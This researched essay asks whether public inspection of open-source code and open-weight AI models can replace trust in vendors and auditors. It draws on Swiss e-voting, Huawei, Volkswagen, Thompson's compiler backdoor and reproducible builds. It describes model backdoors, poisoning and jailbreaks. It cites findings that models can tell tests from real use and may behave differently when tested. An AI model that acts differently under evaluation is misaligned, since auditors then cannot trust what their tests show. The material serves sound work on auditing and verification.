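# Verifying open-source software and open-weight AI models: can public inspection replace trust in vendors and auditors?

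## The argument for public inspection and what it assumes

Public inspection means that anyone can check a computer program or an AI model without the maker's permission and publish the result. Supporters of open-source software have argued since the 1990s that public inspection gives users better grounds for confidence than the usual alternatives, a vendor's word or an auditor's report. A vendor is whoever makes or supplies the product, and an auditor is a named party who gets access to check it and report on it. Much of the technology industry now makes a similar case for AI models.

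### Source code, binaries and weights

A programmer writes a program as source code, which is text that a trained person can read. One line of it might be:

`if age < 18: refuse()`

A processor cannot run that line directly. A program called a compiler first translates the source code into a binary, the machine-readable form that the computer runs. On the processors in most PCs, the comparison with 18 can compile to three bytes, `83 F8 12`, the last of which is 18 in base sixteen. Someone who knows the processor can work out the comparison from the bytes, but not that the number was an age, because the names are gone. Real binaries are millions of bytes long. People who inspect software therefore prefer to read source code, so they usually don't read the binary that actually runs.

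An AI model gets its behaviour from weights, which are numbers set by a training procedure rather than typed in by a person. Suppose a lender scores applicants with the formula 0.8 × income − 1.3 × debt. The training procedure adjusted the weights, 0.8 and −1.3, until the scores fitted the record of past loans. A reader can see from these two labelled weights that debt lowers the score, but a large language model has billions of weights, and none has a label like "debt". Weights also do nothing on their own. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* describes a model as its weights, its architecture (the arrangement of the arithmetic) and the inference code that runs it. A reviewer can read the inference code like any other software.

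### Grades of openness

Makers differ in how much of a system they release. Outsiders have black-box access to a closed model, meaning they can send inputs and observe outputs. Weights or source code give them white-box access, which also lets them examine the inside. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, distinguishes seven levels of release for models, four of them closed to some degree. A coarser scale is enough for the question of inspection. The model examples below follow the classification that Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) drew up in October 2026 in *Can Open Be Too Open?*.

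| Grade | What the maker releases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Closed software or model | A binary, or only a connection to the maker's servers | Microsoft Windows; GPT-5, Claude, Gemini 3 |
| Open-weight model | Weights that anyone can download, often without training data or training code | Llama 4, Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4 |
| Fully open model | Weights, training code and all or most of the training data | OLMo, Pythia, Apertus 1.5 |
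| Open-source software | Source code that anyone may read, change and redistribute | Linux |

Some models fall between the rows, such as Spain's ALIA, which comes with its weights and training pipeline but without its data. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) treats openness as a property of each component separately, including system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and operating records. This approach suits inspection because each check needs particular components. For example, checking whether a model was trained on a hospital's records requires the data, and the weights may be of little help.

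The phrase "open-source AI" is confusing. For software, the Open Source Initiative, the body behind the usual definition of open source, requires source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". For a model, that form is less obvious. A developer can adapt a model by training its weights a little further without the original data, but would want that data to find out where a behaviour came from. The Initiative requires detailed information about the training data, but not all of the data itself. According to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026), that choice remains contested, and Zingg and colleagues consider it too loose. Their own standard for a fully open model accepts "a large percentage" of the data. A suspicious reviewer still couldn't rule out poisoning, because a few poisoned documents can be enough to corrupt a model and the original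 developer may have withheld them.

### Publishing, inspecting, verifying and trusting

The Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, wrote in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) that anyone can inspect open-source software, "find and fix flaws in it, and depend on it with confidence". That confidence is justified only if people actually inspect the software and find and fix its flaws, which permission to inspect does not guarantee.

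A small clinic might use an open-source program to book appointments. The developer has published the program once its source code is on a public website, even if nobody ever opens the files. Someone inspects the program by examining some or all of it, with any level of skill. A reviewer verifies a claim about the program, such as that version 4.2 sends no patient names over the network, by showing that the claim is true with a check that others can repeat.

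Verification always concerns a particular claim. For example, a user can verify that a downloaded weights file is identical to the developer's by comparing its hash, a short fingerprint of the file, with the hash the developer announced. This check tells the user nothing about how the model behaves. The clinic trusts the program when it relies on the program for something the clinic has not verified itself. It may have good reasons for this trust or none, and it can trust closed software in the same way.

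The more careful advocates distinguish between these. The Linux Foundation concedes in the same statement that openness alone "does not guarantee trust", and lists testing, safeguards and human oversight among the things still needed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that releasing weights lets more people study a model, which makes harmful flaws more likely to be found, "though this is not guaranteed".

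### Accidental and deliberate faults

A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can use, and most vulnerabilities get into software by accident. For example, a programmer might reserve memory for a name of 100 characters but forget to check the length. An attacker can then send a longer name, and the extra characters overwrite whatever is stored next to it in memory. A backdoor is a hidden function that someone added on purpose, such as a line of code that accepts one secret password for every account.

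Models can have both unintended weaknesses and planted backdoors. A jailbreak is a prompt that exploits an unintended weakness to get help that the developer trained the model to refuse. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase, and then does what whoever planted the backdoor wanted. That could be an outsider who posts poisoned text where developers gather training data, someone who passes off an altered copy of the weights as the original, an employee, or the developer itself.

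Inspection may catch accidental faults but miss deliberate backdoors. Nobody designed an accidental fault to escape notice, and each extra user runs the program a little differently, so one of them may hit it by chance. A backdoor does nothing in ordinary use, so ten million people without the password can use the program for years and never trigger it. Someone has to search the code for it, and whoever wrote it expected that and perhaps made it look like an honest mistake.

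Some deliberate backdoors are easier to find than accidental flaws, though. Anyone who reads the right line can spot a secret password, whereas experts can miss an arithmetic error in an encryption routine. Publication might also deter backdoors even where few people look, if those who would plant them fear discovery. Zingg and colleagues doubt that this argument has much force where the real chance of detection is low.

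### From Kerckhoffs to the open-weights letter

*Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* (Anderson) traces the idea behind public inspection to nineteenth-century cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second, which cryptographers now call Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy captures it. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) restates this in modern terms as the requirement that security lie in the choice of keys and that designers regard everything else as public.

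Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher system should not depend on keeping its code tables, dictionaries and devices secret, because an army that hands these to many officers can lose them in any engagement. He wanted designers to plan for disclosure but did not recommend it, and his principle has nothing to do with strangers finding mistakes.

Reviewers entered the argument later, with Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's design principles, which *Security Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) dates to 1975. Their principle of "open design", quoted in Shostack's *Friday Star Wars*, starts from Kerckhoffs's separation of mechanism and key and adds two benefits. Many reviewers can examine the mechanism without making it less secure, and a sceptical user "may be allowed to convince himself" that the system is adequate. The second benefit concerns whom a user has to believe, which is what the later debate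 is about.

Eric Raymond, a programmer and advocate of open source, made the claim about numbers. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), he tried to explain why Linux, an operating system developed in public, had so few bugs. His answer was that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," which he called Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, the project's leader. A shallow bug is one that somebody finds easy.

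The longer version, in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, makes a weaker claim. Raymond wrote that if the base of testers and co-developers is large enough, someone will characterise *almost* every problem quickly and someone will find the fix obvious. He reasoned that testers stress a program in different ways and with different tools, and that those who send in fixes are self-selected for interest and ability. Torvalds added that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is harder. All of this concerns debugging, and Raymond's reasons do not cover an author who is hiding something.

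Raymond soon claimed more. In an interview excerpted by Webster (1999) in *Eric Raymond -- Interview by Michael Nadeau*, he pointed out that cryptographers refuse to rely on algorithms that have had no peer review, and said the same reasoning holds wherever security and reliability matter. After reports of back doors in commercial software, he wrote in *Designed for Insecurity -- reprised* that closed source "can't be trusted, because you can't see what it's doing". In May 2004, after the source code of Cisco's network equipment was stolen (Techdirt, *How Good Is Cisco's Security Planning?*, 2004), he published a new version of Kerckhoffs's principle in *If only Cisco code had been open source*. It held that a security design is already untrustworthy unless it assumes that the enemy has the source, and that one should therefore "never trust closed source".

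That "therefore" skips a step, because a vendor could build a product to withstand disclosure, as Kerckhoffs asked, and still keep the source code secret. Raymond also needs the claim that customers have no good way of knowing whether the product would withstand disclosure. That claim leaves open whether an audit could provide the missing evidence.

The argument became prominent in discussions of AI models in July 2026. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had nearly matched the performance of leading American systems. Its debut set off an industry campaign against restrictions on open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). An early version of the campaign's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 by 2 August,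 including NVIDIA, Amazon and OpenAI.

Most of the letter is about competition, cost and customers' control. Its argument about safety is that open-source software showed transparency "can be more secure than obscurity", so AI safety "may depend" on letting more people test and strengthen models. The Linux Foundation, a signatory, described the letter three days after its date and made the stronger claim that the precedent from software was "repeatedly proven". By November, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treated the transparency of open weights as "a governance mechanism in its own right".

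Anthropic did not sign the letter. It agreed with much of it but disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and it wanted pre-release testing to settle such questions. Zingg and colleagues object to the software analogy itself.

### Four premises and a conclusion

The signatories do not go so far as to claim that people who use open-weight models can stop trusting the developers. To reach that conclusion from the fact that anyone may look, the argument needs four premises:

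1. What the maker publishes is what runs.
2. Enough competent people look.
3. A competent look would reveal the fault.
4. Findings become public, and someone corrects the fault.

Therefore users need not trust the vendor or a chosen auditor.

The first premise is correspondence between what reviewers inspect and what users run. For software, this means that the binary on the user's machine was built from the published source code. For a model, it means both that the weights came from the training process the developer describes and that a company offering the model as a service is running those weights. Without this correspondence, even a faultless review may not apply to what users run.

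The second premise is about who does the inspecting, and the third is about what even the most able inspectors could find. The two are easy to confuse because nobody would find anything if either failed. The fourth covers what happens after someone finds a fault. The finder may sell it to an attacker, or report it to a maintainer (the person responsible for an open-source project, often an unpaid volunteer) who has no time to deal with it. A correction also protects only the users who install it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) report in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* that the security expert Bruce Schneier set roughly the second and fourth premises as conditions, saying that open source can increase security only if people actually study the code and developers fix it promptly.

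The premises work as a chain. For any one fault, let *p*₁ be the chance that the first premise holds, *p*₂ the chance that the second holds given the first, and so on. The chance that public inspection gets rid of the fault is then

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄.

If each probability is 0.9, an invented value, *P* is about 0.66. If a program has ten such faults and they are independent, the chance that inspection removes all ten is under 2%, and an attacker may need only one. Adding reviewers raises *p*₂ but does not always help. If *p*₃ is 0.1 because examination rarely reveals that kind of fault, *P* cannot exceed 0.1 however many people look.

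The strength of the conclusion depends on what "replacing" trust means. In the strongest sense, the user has personally verified everything that matters and relies on nobody else's honesty or skill. Hardly any user of a modern computer is in that position.

A more modest claim is that public inspection reduces how much users need to trust the vendor. They still rely partly on the vendor's honesty, but a vendor who wants to cheat must hide it from strangers with access to the code or weights as well as from customers.

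Trust can also move to someone else. If the clinic's staff cannot read code and rely on volunteers who can, they are trusting the volunteers instead of the vendor. Zingg and colleagues give an example from AI, in which a developer trains a model inside protected hardware that issues an attestation, a signed statement about which software it is running. The user no longer has to trust the developer's account of the training, but does have to trust whoever vouches for the hardware, typically the chip's manufacturer.

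Shifting trust from the vendor to other parties can be well worth doing. A chipmaker has less reason than the developer to lie about a particular model, and reviewers who do not know one another would all have to miss a fault, or collude, for it to get through. But a user who no longer has to trust the vendor may have to trust five other parties instead, and needs to know who they are to compare an open product with a closed one.

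## What vendors' assurances and private audits can establish

The vendor of a closed product knows it best and may be legally liable for false statements about it, but also profits from favourable ones. An audit should correct for the resulting bias.

A private auditor can also see more than the public, even when the source code is public. The auditor may, under contract, interview engineers, read internal records of known faults and visit the rooms where the vendor builds and runs the product. In return, the vendor usually has a say in who pays, what the auditor examines and who may read the result.

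### Paying the auditor

An auditor chosen and paid by the vendor risks losing the client by reporting many faults. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides some of the best evidence on how much this matters. It describes a randomised experiment on pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when independent measurements showed higher emissions. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had someone else repeat some of their measurements.

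Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories later polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone.

### The Swiss Post voting system

From 2016, four Swiss cantons used sVote, an online voting system that the Barcelona company Scytl built for Swiss Post. In 2018 Swiss Post sought certification of a new version for use by all voters. The law required several examinations, and the provider commissioned most of them from an accredited body, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Redesign and relaunch of trials* (2020). The Gujarat factories had likewise commissioned their own audits.

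Swiss law also required the source code of the new version to be public. Swiss Post released it on 7 February 2019, but anyone who used the official copy had to agree not to publish a vulnerability until 45 days after their last exchange with the owners about it. Scytl (2019) soon noticed unofficial copies online. Haines, Lewis and colleagues explain in *How not to prove your election outcome* that they worked from freely circulating copies like these, and later agreed a timetable for disclosure with the authorities.

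On 12 March 2019, Lewis, Pereira and Teague showed in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* that someone running part of the system could change votes and still produce a valid-looking proof that nothing had changed. The flaw was in the mixing stage, where a chain of servers shuffles the encrypted votes so that nobody can link a vote to a voter. A dishonest server could swap in different votes, so each server has to prove that the same votes came out as went in.

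The proof depends on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. A server commits to a number *m* without revealing it, and should be unable to change it afterwards. In the simplest scheme of this kind, the server picks a random number *r* and publishes

*C* = *g*<sup>*m*</sup> × *h*<sup>*r*</sup>,

where *g* and *h* are fixed public values and all the arithmetic is modular. The seal holds only if nobody knows the exponent *t* for which *h* = *g*<sup>*t*</sup>. Anyone who does know it can pretend that the envelope contained another number, *m*′, by announcing *r*′ = *r* + (*m* − *m*′)/*t* instead of *r*. Both pairs give the same *C*. Swiss Post's system offered no evidence of how it had generated such values, so nobody could rule out that a server knew the secret exponent.

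Swiss Post's *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* called the error critical but stressed that an attacker would need to control its secured infrastructure and have help from several insiders. That is a fair point about how likely an attack was, but a weaker defence of the design, because the proofs were meant to expose insiders. The law required the result to be verifiable as long as at least one server-side component was honest.

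Later that month, researchers reported another flaw, which also affected the system already in use. Voters receive a paper sheet with a secret code for each choice, and check that the right code appears on screen after they vote. Haines and colleagues showed that malicious software on the voter's computer could submit a nonsense vote and still obtain the right code. The voter would see nothing wrong, but the vote would be invalid when counted. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Federal Chancellery to review e-voting* (2019) reported no sign that anyone had manipulated past votes. Swiss Post withdrew the system from the 19 May vote.

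Meanwhile, more than 3,000 people attacked the new system in an official public test. They found 16 breaches of best practice but never got into the ballot box. A handful of cryptographers found the serious faults by reading the code and its documentation. The Chancellery later concluded that the existing controls and certification had missed these faults and "were not effective enough".

Swiss Post stated that the mixing flaw had already been identified in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it, but Scytl (2019) disputed this. If Swiss Post was right, the private process found the flaw but failed to get it fully fixed, and the public had no way to know.

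Switzerland responded by improving the audits as well as keeping the code public. The Chancellery, rather than the provider, would now commission most examinations. It chose experts for their skills rather than their accreditation and promised to publish their reports. From July 2021, it paid three of the researchers who had exposed flaws in the old system to examine its successor. In their *Report on the Swiss Post e-Voting System* (Haines, Pereira and Teague, 2022), they found that clearer documentation had revealed many existing problems. They also said bluntly that the review was still adding to the list of open questions.

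Swiss Post's revised system has been in use since 2023. In its 2026 public test, Swiss Post received 85 reports, confirmed six and paid about 38,000 francs in rewards (Swiss Post, 2026). Neither code review nor public testing covers everything that can go wrong in an election. The canton of Basel-Stadt suspended its e-voting trials in March 2026 after it could not recover 2,048 electronic votes. *Swiss canton suspends e-voting after 2,048 ballots lost to USB failure* (2026) attributes the loss to a USB fault.

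### The Huawei evaluation centre

Britain tried a private arrangement with far deeper access. In 2010, Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, opened a centre in Banbury under an agreement with the British government. The centre's staff could examine Huawei's source code, which stayed closed to everyone else. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget, but the staff needed the same level of security clearance as British intelligence officers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, approved the centre's work programme. An oversight board chaired by the agency's head, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair, reported on the centre every year.

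The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year. It told British network operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. One mobile base station's software contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. In places, Huawei's programmers had also redefined the name of a safe memory function so that it called an unsafe one, which a reviewer reading the code could easily have missed.

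The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) concluded that, despite the staff's access, nobody could be confident that the source code in Banbury was precisely what Huawei had used to build the binaries in British networks. The centre tried to rebuild four products from source and compare the results with Huawei's binaries, a looser version of the test that reproducible builds allow. Huawei's build machines held leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its tools could produce different output from the same source. The centre had a repeatable build of one product, but no British operator could deploy that version.

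By the end of 2020, Huawei had supplied eight product builds that the centre could link to their source, and it had fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported that year. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* still found no overall improvement in software quality. The board had cautioned in 2019 that linking a binary to its source gives no assurance that the source is secure.

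The accountancy firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei each year and, for 2018, found no major concerns. The audit covered budgets, recruitment, planning and reporting but, by agreement with the board, not the staff's technical competence or whether the whole arrangement was suitable. Someone who knew only that the result was good could easily have taken it as reassurance about Huawei's equipment.

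In 2020, a contractual matter also limited the agency's practical freedom to choose what the centre examined, and the board objected.

On the whole, the Huawei centre is good evidence for private audits. It found serious defects, and the government published its unflattering conclusions. But outsiders could not repeat any of the work. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects, but a foreign government or a sceptical citizen could not check this, so they had to decide whether to believe the NCSC.

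### Volkswagen's emissions software

American regulators tested Volkswagen's diesel cars in laboratories by driving them on rollers according to a fixed schedule, and the cars passed. In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, and drove them on ordinary roads. Both Volkswagens met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

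The engineers published these results in 2014 without accusing anyone of cheating. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and carried out a recall, but Californian regulators found that the recalled cars still polluted too much. The company admitted cheating in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next diesel models. Its software, installed in about 11 million cars worldwide, recognised the official test from signs such as the car's speed and a steering wheel that hardly moved, and only then turned the emissions controls up fully.

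The engineers found that the exhaust from Volkswagen's cars was dirty by measuring it, without access to the source code. Outsiders can sometimes verify a claim about a closed product this way, if the claim is about something measurable and they can test the product in ordinary use. But the measurements could not show why the exhaust was dirty, so Volkswagen was able to make excuses for more than a year.

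Publishing the code might not have exposed the fraud sooner. *How They Did It* (Contag et al., 2017) later identified the cheating function in the binary from the cars' engine computers, under a name that suggested it dealt with engine noise. A casual reader might have skipped it, though an expert could have worked out its purpose. Two months before it accused Volkswagen, the US Environmental Protection Agency had itself opposed a copyright exemption for people who wanted to examine or modify car software, because it feared that owners would tamper with emissions controls.

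### Security that rivals can agree on

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *The importance of full-stack openness and verifiability* (2025) that openness lets parties who distrust each other have common knowledge that a product is secure. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Buterin accepts that a closed product can be secure, but he argues that even a very good one cannot provide this common knowledge.

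Suppose an honest auditor examines a closed voting system and finds it secure. The winning party believes the auditor, but the losing party suspects that the government chose a friendly one, and the auditor cannot show it the evidence. The parties may still dispute who won, even if the system is secure. If the code is open, each party can have its own experts inspect it, and each knows that the other can do the same.

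Two rival parties could also achieve this without publication, by each sending experts to read the code in a locked room. That could work for a few governments or companies, but not for all of a country's voters. Buterin's argument is therefore strongest where the people who need convincing are numerous or not known in advance. It also assumes that the voting machines run the published code.

Aviation, which Buterin himself uses as an example, is a harder test. Aircraft makers keep their flight software secret, yet rival states allow the same aircraft into their skies. Most passengers also believe that flying is safe and expect others to believe it. Most of the reasons for this shared confidence lie outside the software. A crash is almost impossible to hide, official investigators publish its causes, and a manufacturer has little to gain from an aircraft that crashes.

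The Boeing 737 MAX showed that confidence in an aircraft's certification depends heavily on trust between regulators. The US Federal Aviation Administration had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. In 2018 and 2019, two of the planes crashed after faulty sensor data led flight-control software to push the nose down, killing 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, two days before the United States did, and European regulators insisted on their own review before letting it fly again.

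Taken strictly, Buterin's claim is too broad, because a closed product can earn confidence among rivals if its failures are visible and it has a long record. His argument does hold for products whose failures can go unseen. A changed vote may leave no trace, and a backdoor that nobody has used yet has no record of failure.

### Deterrence and false confidence

Whether publishing code deters someone from hiding a function in a product depends on the stakes as well as the chance of discovery. Someone who hides a function gains *G* if it stays hidden and loses *L* if it is discovered. If they estimate the chance of discovery as *q* and consider only expected gains and losses, they will hold back when *q* × *L* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *G*. Publishing the code raises *q* because they cannot know who will read it.

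The Volkswagen case supports the idea that *q* matters. The scandal cost the company more than 30 billion dollars, so *L* was enormous, yet it did not deter the people responsible, presumably because they thought discovery unlikely. But the argument covers only deliberate faults, since nobody can be deterred from a mistake they don't know they are making.

Critics reply that openness can create false confidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's own review of a program would catch a certain fault half the time. The company then makes the program open source, and outsiders have a 20% chance of catching the fault. If the company relies on them and cuts its own review until it also has only a 20% chance, the combined chance of catching the fault is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%, down from 50% before the program was opened.

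Certificates can have the same effect. When Swiss Post announced the critical error in March 2019, it still described the published source code as "certified". Asking who examined what, and when, helps with both problems. A published audit report can show this better than a public repository, which rarely shows who has read the code.

### Auditing AI models

Many outside evaluators of closed AI models have only black-box access. They can prove that a model is capable of some bad behaviour by making it happen once, but showing that it never happens is much harder. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each test, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After 10,000 clean tests, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that *p* is below about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. At that rate, a service that answers 100 million requests a day could still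 misbehave 30,000 times a day.

Even this limit applies only to requests like those in the tests, and the tests are unlikely to include a backdoor's trigger. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's software did. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could tell records of tests from records of real use far better than chance, though not as well as people could.

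Casper and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors also need white-box access and documents about how the developer trained and tested the model. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, only the teams with the weights and training data discovered an objective that colleagues had planted in a model. Developers worry that weights worth billions of dollars could leak through such access. An auditor working on the developer's premises would reduce that risk, but would depend more on the developer's cooperation.

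Proposals for audits differ on the same points as the Swiss and British arrangements. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits signatories to independent outside evaluation of their most capable models. Signatories appoint the evaluator themselves, and they can skip the evaluation if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if they search for a qualified evaluator and find none. Under California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators but need not hire any.

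SB 813, another California bill from 2025, would have had the state license private bodies to certify AI models. An early version offered certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Developers could have chosen among the licensed bodies, which would have given those bodies a reason to be lenient, as the Gujarat auditors were.

The most ambitious plan comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit founded by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles much of today's outside testing, in which testers have limited time and access. The highest should be reliable enough to support a treaty between rival states, even if a company is trying to deceive its auditors. An audit at that level would have to convince governments that trust neither the company nor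 each other, so they would also need to agree on who the auditors are.

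## Whether the program that runs matches the published code

Users of open-source software have much the same problem as Huawei's evaluators in Banbury, because they can read the source code but few build their programs from it. Most Linux users install binaries from a distribution such as Debian, which collects tens of thousands of open-source programs, builds each one into a package and signs a list of the packages' hashes. The signature shows that a package came from Debian, but not that Debian's build machine used the published source code or that no intruder had tampered with the machine.

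Users who distrust the distribution can compile the source code themselves, but they then rely on the compiler.

### A backdoor that appears in no source code

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained the danger in his 1983 Turing Award lecture, published as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). His attack exploits the fact that compilers usually compile themselves. The C compiler on Thompson's system was written in C, so a programmer made each new version by running the old compiler's binary on the new source code, which meant that every compiler binary descended from an earlier one.

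Information can pass from one compiler to the next without appearing in the source code. In C, a programmer types `\n` for a new line, and the compiler has to replace it with the number 10. The first compiler to do this needs source code that contains the 10. Once that compiler is in use, the programmer can rewrite its source as, in effect, "replace `\n` with the value of `\n`". The existing binary fills in the 10 when it compiles the new source, and so does every later one, although the number is no longer in the source.

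Thompson combined this with a known trick for writing a program that prints its own source code. The attack then takes four steps:

1. The attacker adds two rules to the compiler's source code. When the compiler processes the login program, it inserts a line that accepts a secret password. When it processes its own source code, it inserts both rules again, using the self-printing trick to supply their text.
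2. The attacker compiles this altered source with the ordinary compiler and installs the resulting binary.
3. The attacker deletes the two rules from the source code, which is now exactly as it was before.
4. Later, a suspicious user reads the source code, finds nothing wrong and recompiles everything. The installed binary recognises the compiler's source and puts the rules into the new compiler, which puts the backdoor into the new login program.

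Russ Cox, then the technical lead of the Go programming language, got the original code from Thompson and ran it on a simulated machine, as he describes in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023). The code was 99 lines long, plus a 20-line script. The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes and the altered one 12,918. When Cox recompiled the clean source with the altered compiler, the result was again 12,918 bytes, and the password "codenih" opened the administrator's account.

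Thompson had also tried the attack on colleagues around 1975, when he let another Unix group at Bell Labs copy the altered compiler. A bug made the binary grow each time it compiled itself. The group noticed and eventually got rid of the backdoor, though Thompson said they never worked out what it was. He ended his lecture by warning that no "amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people who use untrusted code. Programmers have since found several partial defenses.

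### Rebuilding a program and comparing the results

A reproducible build gives a bit-for-bit identical binary whenever anyone builds the same source code in the same specified environment. Most builds are not reproducible at first, because the binaries include incidental details of the build. Many programs record when they were compiled, so two builds a minute apart differ. Others record the folder or file name, which is why two of Cox's altered compilers differed in six bytes.

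Once developers have removed such details, outsiders can check a Debian package as follows:

1. Debian's build machine compiles the package and records the exact version of the compiler and of every other package it used.
2. A rebuilder, meaning someone with a separate machine, downloads the same source code and recreates the environment from that record.
3. The rebuilder builds the package and compares it with the one that Debian distributes.
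4. The rebuilder publishes a signed statement of the result.

Debian's *Reproducible builds* lists what may differ between the two machines, including the clock, the processor model and the version of the kernel (the core of the operating system).

The share of packages that pass varies widely between software collections. The Debian figures below come from *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) and show results on 9 May 2026 for the type of processor in most PCs. The other figures come from papers summarised in the monthly reports of Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that coordinates much of this work.

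| Collection | Share that rebuilds identically |
|---|---|
| Debian's next release | 97.2% |
| Debian's current stable release | 95.6% |
| Security updates to the stable release | 82.7% |
| Nix, another large package collection | Over 90% |
| Popular Python packages | 15.4% or 19.1%, depending on the rebuilding tool |
| Docker images, which bundle a program with its surroundings | 2.7% of those that build at all |

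Users most need to install security updates quickly, but these do worst of the three Debian groups, although only 15 source packages in that small group failed. Python's main package index has no defined way to do reproducible builds (Cannon, 2026, *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*). Many of the Python mismatches are harmless. In *No Snake Oil*, a paper summarised by Reproducible Builds, Dietrich, Sun and colleagues wrote a tool that ignores differences they consider irrelevant. It accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that had used the same source code. Anyone who relies on the tool has to trust its rules about which differences matter.

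Debian has started to enforce the standard. Since 9 May 2026, its release team has kept two kinds of package out of the next release: new ones that rebuilders cannot reproduce and existing ones that stop being reproducible (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). Gevers later added that there would be exceptions, and distinguished this check from an older stress test that builds each package twice under deliberately varied conditions. Reproducible Builds found 95.4% of packages for the next release reproducible in that test. The test never examines the binary that users receive, so a package can pass even if an intruder has altered Debian's copy.

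The percentage of packages that are reproducible also counts every package equally, regardless of its importance. In *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released*, kpcyrd (2025) gave the Linux kernel as an example of a package that was not yet reproducible. A backdoor in the kernel could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

Rebuilders also have to act fairly soon after a program is published. Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the F-Droid store had confirmed as reproducible when it published them. Reproducible Builds reported that 83% still built, and 94% of those matched the published version. Someone checking an old version would therefore succeed about 78% of the time. Failures usually occurred because a component the app needed was no longer available.

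### A user with three rebuilders

kpcyrd's tool lets users refuse any package that too few rebuilders of their choice have confirmed. Suppose a user picks rebuilders at a university, a company and a hobbyist's home, and requires two confirmations. The user's computer downloads an update and calculates its hash, which in shortened, invented form is `9f3c…a1`. The rebuilders have published these hashes for the same version:

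| Rebuilder | Hash | Matches the download? |
|---|---|---|
| University | `9f3c…a1` | Yes |
| Company | `9f3c…a1` | Yes |
| Hobbyist | `41d0…7e` | No |

Two of the three published hashes match the download, so the update goes ahead. The hobbyist may have a badly configured machine, but someone should investigate the mismatch. If an intruder had planted a backdoor on Debian's build machine, the download would have had a different hash, perhaps `77b2…05`. The university and the company would still have published `9f3c…a1`, so the tool would have blocked the update.

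To get past the check, the intruder would need to control two of the rebuilders as well. If the chance of controlling each one is 1% and these chances are independent, the chance of controlling at least two is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or 0.03%. The chances are unlikely to be fully independent, though. Levsen counted only five or six installations for Debian of rebuilderd, the program that does the rebuilding, so a flaw in rebuilderd could affect them all.

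The tool's documentation, *repro-threshold 0.1.0*, describes it as "very experimental". Users also have to list packages that they will "blindly trust", since a machine with only reproducible packages is not yet practical. Even when a package passes verification, a flaw in the ordinary installer can undermine the check. *This Week in Package Management* (Nesbitt, 2026) reported in November that Debian had recently fixed a flaw in its installer, APT, that let an attacker on the network replace a package after APT had verified it. Google's Play Store also broke reproducible builds for the messaging app Signal, according to Reproducible Builds (2025).

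### Testing one compiler with another

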